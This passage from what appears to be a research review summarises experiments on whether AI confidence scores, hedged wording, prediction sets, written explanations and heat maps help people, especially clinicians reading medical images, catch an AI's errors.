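The apparent advantage of the bare probability is uncertain, because a test across all four kinds of support gave a *p*-value of .055. If the kind of support made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. With 20 students in each group and four AI errors per student, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The groups also saw different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations, while a specialised network supplied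 the probabilities, so one system's errors may have been easier to spot.

In the second experiment, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The AI was again right on six, and this time explanations clearly did best.

| Support on the LSAT questions | Overall accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
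| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Accepting every answer from the AI would have given 60%, so only the group with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments better than visual patterns. ChatGPT-5 also often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so we can learn little from this result about how students would have used a score that separated right answers from wrong ones.

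On the visual puzzles, students didn't fully use the information in the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. They based this on answers already collected, so a new group might not reach the same figure.

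Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was about the same, 48.8%, when they also saw a written explanation or a heat map. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, didn't rise when they saw the answer, but it rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

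### Hedged wording

A chatbot can express doubt in words instead of numbers. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether such hedges help by showing 210 people recorded exchanges from a game in which a player tells an AI which puzzle pieces to place but can't see the AI's board. Participants said whether they would accept the AI's latest move. The AI had chosen the right piece in only about 36% of these moves.

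| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

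With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description of the piece helped considerably, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges helped further, and they then did about as well as people who could see the board.

But the researchers had placed those hedges using knowledge of which moves were wrong, which no real system would have. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the realistic version, the AI stated a probability that each piece was the intended one, and software added a hedge when the entropy of these probabilities was high. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% error rate for all moves.

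Participants still took the hedges seriously. They accepted 49% of the right moves that the software hedged, while people who saw the same moves without hedges accepted 87%. For the hedged wrong moves, the figures were 41% and 57%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge was slightly higher, at 62% compared with 56%, perhaps because some readers took the absence of a hedge as a good sign.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good. The harm is plausible but not established, since the difference between the group that saw these hedges and the group that saw only descriptions wasn't statistically significant. Participants also said what they would do in the game rather than playing it.

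Models may not signal uncertainty without being prompted. When researchers replayed the instructions to three models, GPT-4.1 responded with a clarifying question 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Manufacturers often state a system's overall accuracy, but this figure is the same for every patient, so it can't help a radiologist decide which outputs to doubt. Separate figures for portable and other scanners, as in the earlier example, would give her a reason to check some images more carefully.

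In an experiment with 272 people, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve people's decisions, but describing its performance on similar past cases did. This helped especially when the AI was confident but wrong, which is when a confidence score misleads most. Participants who made better decisions didn't report understanding the AI better.

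The original experiment seems to be in *Beyond Predictions* (2025). After a training phase, participants made 40 predictions with an AI that was right 80% of the time, and the number of correct decisions determined their bonus.

Overall accuracy can still change how much people rely on an AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted an AI's answers more than its stated confidence did. Relying more on an accurate system is reasonable, but it also means accepting more of its wrong answers.

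A figure for similar cases requires enough past cases with known outcomes, and someone has to decide what counts as similar.

### Prediction sets compared with fixed lists

The best evidence that prediction sets help comes from a randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues, who published their plan in advance. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. The two kinds of list contained the correct label about equally often.

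| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Coverage of the prediction sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average labels per set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy of the model's top label | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

People with prediction sets were significantly more accurate on all three tasks than people with fixed lists or no help. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with fixed lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. In a follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the emotion sets to an average of 2.77 labels while keeping the same coverage, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Prediction sets didn't consistently make people faster.

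On the emotion and name tasks, however, the model's top label was right more often than people with prediction sets were. Someone who always chose it would have got 67.2% of the emotions right instead of 59.1%. The trial didn't show anyone this label on its own, and the prediction sets didn't indicate which label the model ranked first. The trial therefore shows that people do better with a list of varying length than with a list of three, but it didn't test whether they do better than with a single answer and a confidence score.

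Hullman and colleagues cite a study of image labelling that compared prediction sets with a fixed list that included softmax scores. Prediction sets had their largest advantage on unfamiliar images, where accuracy was only 4 percentage points higher than with the fixed list.

Participants in the trial relied on the sets about as much as the coverage justified. On the emotion task, they chose a label from the set 92% of the time, matching the stated coverage. The screen presented that coverage as the probability that the set shown contained the correct answer, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average across sets.

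The model's weaknesses also affected people's answers. People with prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries. On several objects that the model recognised better than people did, people using prediction sets were sometimes more accurate than either the model or people alone.

### Why coverage is not enough for a decision

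The right action depends on how likely each possibility is and how much harm each mistake would do. A prediction set gives neither, so Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage isn't what a decision-maker needs.

In a simple example, a patient has either pneumonia or pulmonary oedema, and the prediction set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. Treating only the more likely disease does no harm if it is the right one and 5 units of harm if it isn't. Treating both always does 2 units of harm. If the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, treating only the more likely disease causes an average harm of 1.55, so it is the better choice. If both are 0.50, treating only one causes an average harm of 2.5, so treating both is better. The set contains both diseases in each case, so a doctor who sees only the set can't tell whether treating one or both is better.

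A set can also omit the possibility that matters most. In the earlier example with the same two-label set, the X-ray had a 6% chance of showing a tumour. If missing a tumour is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan, the scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds about 2%. A doctor who took the set as the full list of possibilities wouldn't order the scan.

A prediction set can be enough for a doctor who wants to limit the worst outcome. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that such a person does best by considering every label in the set and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. In the treatment example, the doctor would treat both diseases, whatever their probabilities, and accept a harm of 2 to avoid a possible harm of 5.

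Prediction sets may also help in ways this analysis leaves out. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. Participants in an image-labelling study used the sets to check an answer they already had in mind or to decide what to look for. When there are a thousand possible labels and little time, a short list can save effort even if the person still has to work out which label is right.

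## Do heat maps help people catch an AI's errors?

The most direct test of whether heat maps help people catch an AI's errors is to give doctors a faulty AI, show only some of them its maps, and compare their diagnoses. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised experiment with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

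Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The biased model might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heat maps, which could have revealed the bias by highlighting areas unrelated to the disease.

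| | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, and the heat maps barely reduced that loss. With the biased model, people who saw maps were 2.3 points more accurate than people who didn't, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would make up less than two thirds of the loss. A regular user might notice a pattern in the biased model's errors, but participants had little chance to do so because they saw only three patients with that model.

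### Good ratings and better decisions

Clinicians often like these explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical imaging AI. In 37 of the studies, the explanations were heat maps or related methods. The table shows how the reviewers classified the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly.

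| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

By this count, explanations improve decisions almost as often as they increase trust. But the count includes studies in which the AI's prediction, rather than the explanation, produced the improvement. In one study counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The increase after adding the map wasn't statistically significant and amounts to one more correct scan for every five readers.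 It may also be partly due to seeing the scans again, since the map always came last. Neurosurgeons were wrong in 31% of the decisions they changed because of the map.

Other experiments in the review also found no gain from maps, or a loss. Adding coloured maps to an AI's predictions didn't make 16 orthopaedists more accurate. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy was highest with the simplest AI display and fell as the researchers added maps of the tumour's location and more detail. In an emergency department, 45 physicians didn't change their diagnoses when they received an accurate AI's predictions for COVID-19 X-rays, along with Grad-CAM maps, during routine work. That last result is weak evidence about the maps themselves, because the predictions had no effect either.

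Some results were better. A study at three medical centres reported significantly better diagnoses in clinical use, and two before-and-after studies, with nine and four clinicians, also found higher accuracy. The map's design may matter too. In one experiment with 16 clinicians, finer-grained maps in traditional colours led to higher accuracy than coarser ones. But most of this literature is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

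Ratings can mislead because people misjudge how well they understand a display. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought. Clinicians also don't always rate heat maps highly. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons five possible additions to software that outlines anatomy during surgery. The heat map had the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5, and a map of the AI's certainty had the highest, 4.18. The surgeons rated drawings made for the survey and made no decisions with them.

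### Tests with wrong outputs

Overall accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors. Suppose an AI that chooses between two diagnoses is right in 85 of 100 cases, and doctors accept 90% of its right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. On average, they correct six of the AI's 15 errors and get 82.5 cases right. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 4 percentage points, they get 85.3 cases right but correct only 5.4 errors. To learn whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to report results for the AI's wrong outputs separately.

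Only six studies in the review tested safety directly, for example by including wrong outputs on purpose. In one of them, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, whichever explanation they saw. In another, explanations made six clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions.

The largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues found for their review, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, tested heat maps alone and heat maps with numerical information. Neither reduced over-reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. The reviewers left this experiment out of their main count because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand, which makes it better evidence of how people respond to such displays than of how good any heat map method is. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to heat maps when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was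 safe.

### Radiographers and an unreliable AI

In the British study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a poor AI, which was wrong on nine of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. They gave each of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers three of these examinations, drawn at random. Participants said whether each image was abnormal, saw its heat map and answered again. After the last image in each examination, they saw the AI's verdict with a percentage confidence and gave a final answer.

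| | Accuracy before AI | After heat maps | After verdict and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, everyone | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong, everyone | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was right, its verdict helped people but its heat maps didn't. When it was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 4.8 points in total, mostly after they saw the maps, though these changes weren't statistically significant. On examinations that showed an abnormality, the maps caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy, from 62.7% to 58.5%, before the verdict raised it to 70.3%.

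Participants saw the maps before they knew the AI's verdict, so the study doesn't quite test whether a map can expose a wrong one. Some of the improvement after the verdict may also come from having seen every image, since the earlier answers covered single images and the final ones covered a whole examination. Accuracy was low throughout, perhaps partly because 43% of participants took part on a mobile phone.

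Students were more easily swayed than qualified radiographers. They said they changed their minds after 23.5% of the heat maps and 32.7% of the verdicts, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for qualified radiographers. These figures cover both right and wrong outputs. Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Participants seem to have sensed that the AI was unreliable, but its wrong verdicts still pulled them towards wrong answers.

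More specialised readers hardly changed their minds. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 12 radiographers who write formal diagnoses as part of their job. When they saw an abnormality on an image, they compared its position with the heat map. They disagreed with the map completely in 66 of 144 judgements, agreed partly in 46 and fully in 32. Yet the AI's verdict matched the group's majority opinion on 26 of the 30 examinations. A radiographer who treated a misplaced map as a sign of a wrong verdict would therefore have raised many false alarms.

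Participants' trust correlated more strongly with their agreement with the heat map (rank correlation 0.58) than with their agreement with the AI's verdict (0.37). In 216 responses, participants said only twice that the AI would change their minds, and 35 times that it might. The experiment can't show whether they were right to keep their opinions, because the only measure of correctness was their own majority opinion.

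### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

The best evidence for image explanations comes from two studies of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can look like an ordinary mole. The AI in both studies named the features behind its diagnosis in dermatologists' terms, such as "grey patterns", and used Grad-CAM to outline where it had found them. Its engineers had trained it on features that dermatologists had marked.

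In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians diagnose the same lesions three times, at least two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the AI's diagnosis and explanations. The increase from adding explanations was not significant. But compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%.

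Explanations did help in the second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), which tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The gain of 2.8 percentage points was significant, but it amounts to slightly less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist across the 16 images. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

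The researchers suggest several reasons for the different results. In the second study, the AI was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation instead of everything it had detected, and participants had fewer other tasks. In both studies, however, participants always saw the explanations in a later round with the same images, so practice may explain some of the gain.

Neither study included many AI errors. In the first, the AI was 81% accurate, which implies two or three errors among the 14 different lesions each clinician saw. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have increased over-reliance or had no effect.

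In the second study, the AI's accuracy of 86.5% implies that each reader saw about two errors and that the AI was wrong on only six or seven of the 48 images, so a few unusual lesions could decide the result. Eye tracking showed that dermatologists made more fixations on an image when they disagreed with the AI (19.6 on average) than when they agreed (14.2). With explanations, both averages were higher, at 22.7 and 16.7. The extra fixations may reflect more careful checking or just more material to read. On images where the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference in fixations between the two displays.

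Some papers claim, without measuring readers' performance, that heat maps make reading faster or more accurate. Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, write that Grad-CAM maps help radiologists make more accurate decisions and that their system could shorten reading times. In their discussion, they support this with the model's test accuracy, which can't show whether radiologists read scans better or faster with a map.

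### How a map can reassure wrongly

Most false alarms in Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray study came with heat maps concentrated on the chest, and a doctor who sees colour in a sensible place may take it as confirmation of the AI's finding. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews that fit this account. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped an AI's explanations, and others used them to confirm what they already thought. In a follow-up with 41 practitioners, explanations made people more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but didn't help them recognise wrong ones. Both studies concerned drug prescribing rather than images.

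Another difficulty is that a heat map shows where the network found its evidence but not what that evidence was. Chanda and colleagues give the example of a map that marks the lower left of a skin lesion. If a dermatologist finds a sign of melanoma there, she will assume that the AI relied on it. But the same area may contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, and the map doesn't show which of these the AI used. Naming the feature in words, as the melanoma system does, reduces this ambiguity but can't remove it, since a network can also name a feature that isn't there.

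Checking a heat map may also take the same skill as making the diagnosis. To reject a highlighted patch of lung, a doctor must recognise that it is healthy, and a doctor who can do that reliably needs the AI less. If so, explanations should help experts more than beginners when the AI is wrong, while beginners would mostly follow them.

The evidence on whether experience matters is mixed. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining skin lesions under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, with a correlation of 0.2, and those who rarely did this lost the most accuracy. The second study found no relation with years of experience. Among the radiographers, students lost more accuracy than qualified staff when the AI was wrong, but the maps and the AI's verdicts together caused that loss.

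Beginners can also benefit when the AI is right. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. Marks on the X-ray that explained correct advice made the internal and emergency medicine doctors more accurate, but not the radiologists. A mark can help a less experienced doctor notice a real fracture, but the same doctor is probably also less able to dismiss a mark in the wrong place.

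### Explanations that make people compare

Some researchers have tried displays that prompt people to reconsider the AI's answer instead of reassuring them about it. The only two studies that Ud Din and colleagues count as improving safety both took this approach. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a coloured overlay, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and brought their trust closer to the AI's reliability. The reviewers suggest that such displays work because clinicians must weigh alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted region.

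Explanations based on medical concepts have also done well where heat maps did badly. Ten radiologists looking for prostate tumours on MRI scans found attribution maps hard to interpret and poorly placed, and a companion study found that such maps didn't improve detection. In a similar task, seven radiologists who used interactive explanations based on medical concepts scored the scans more accurately. The studies had few readers and different designs, so they support running a larger trial more than they support choosing a product.
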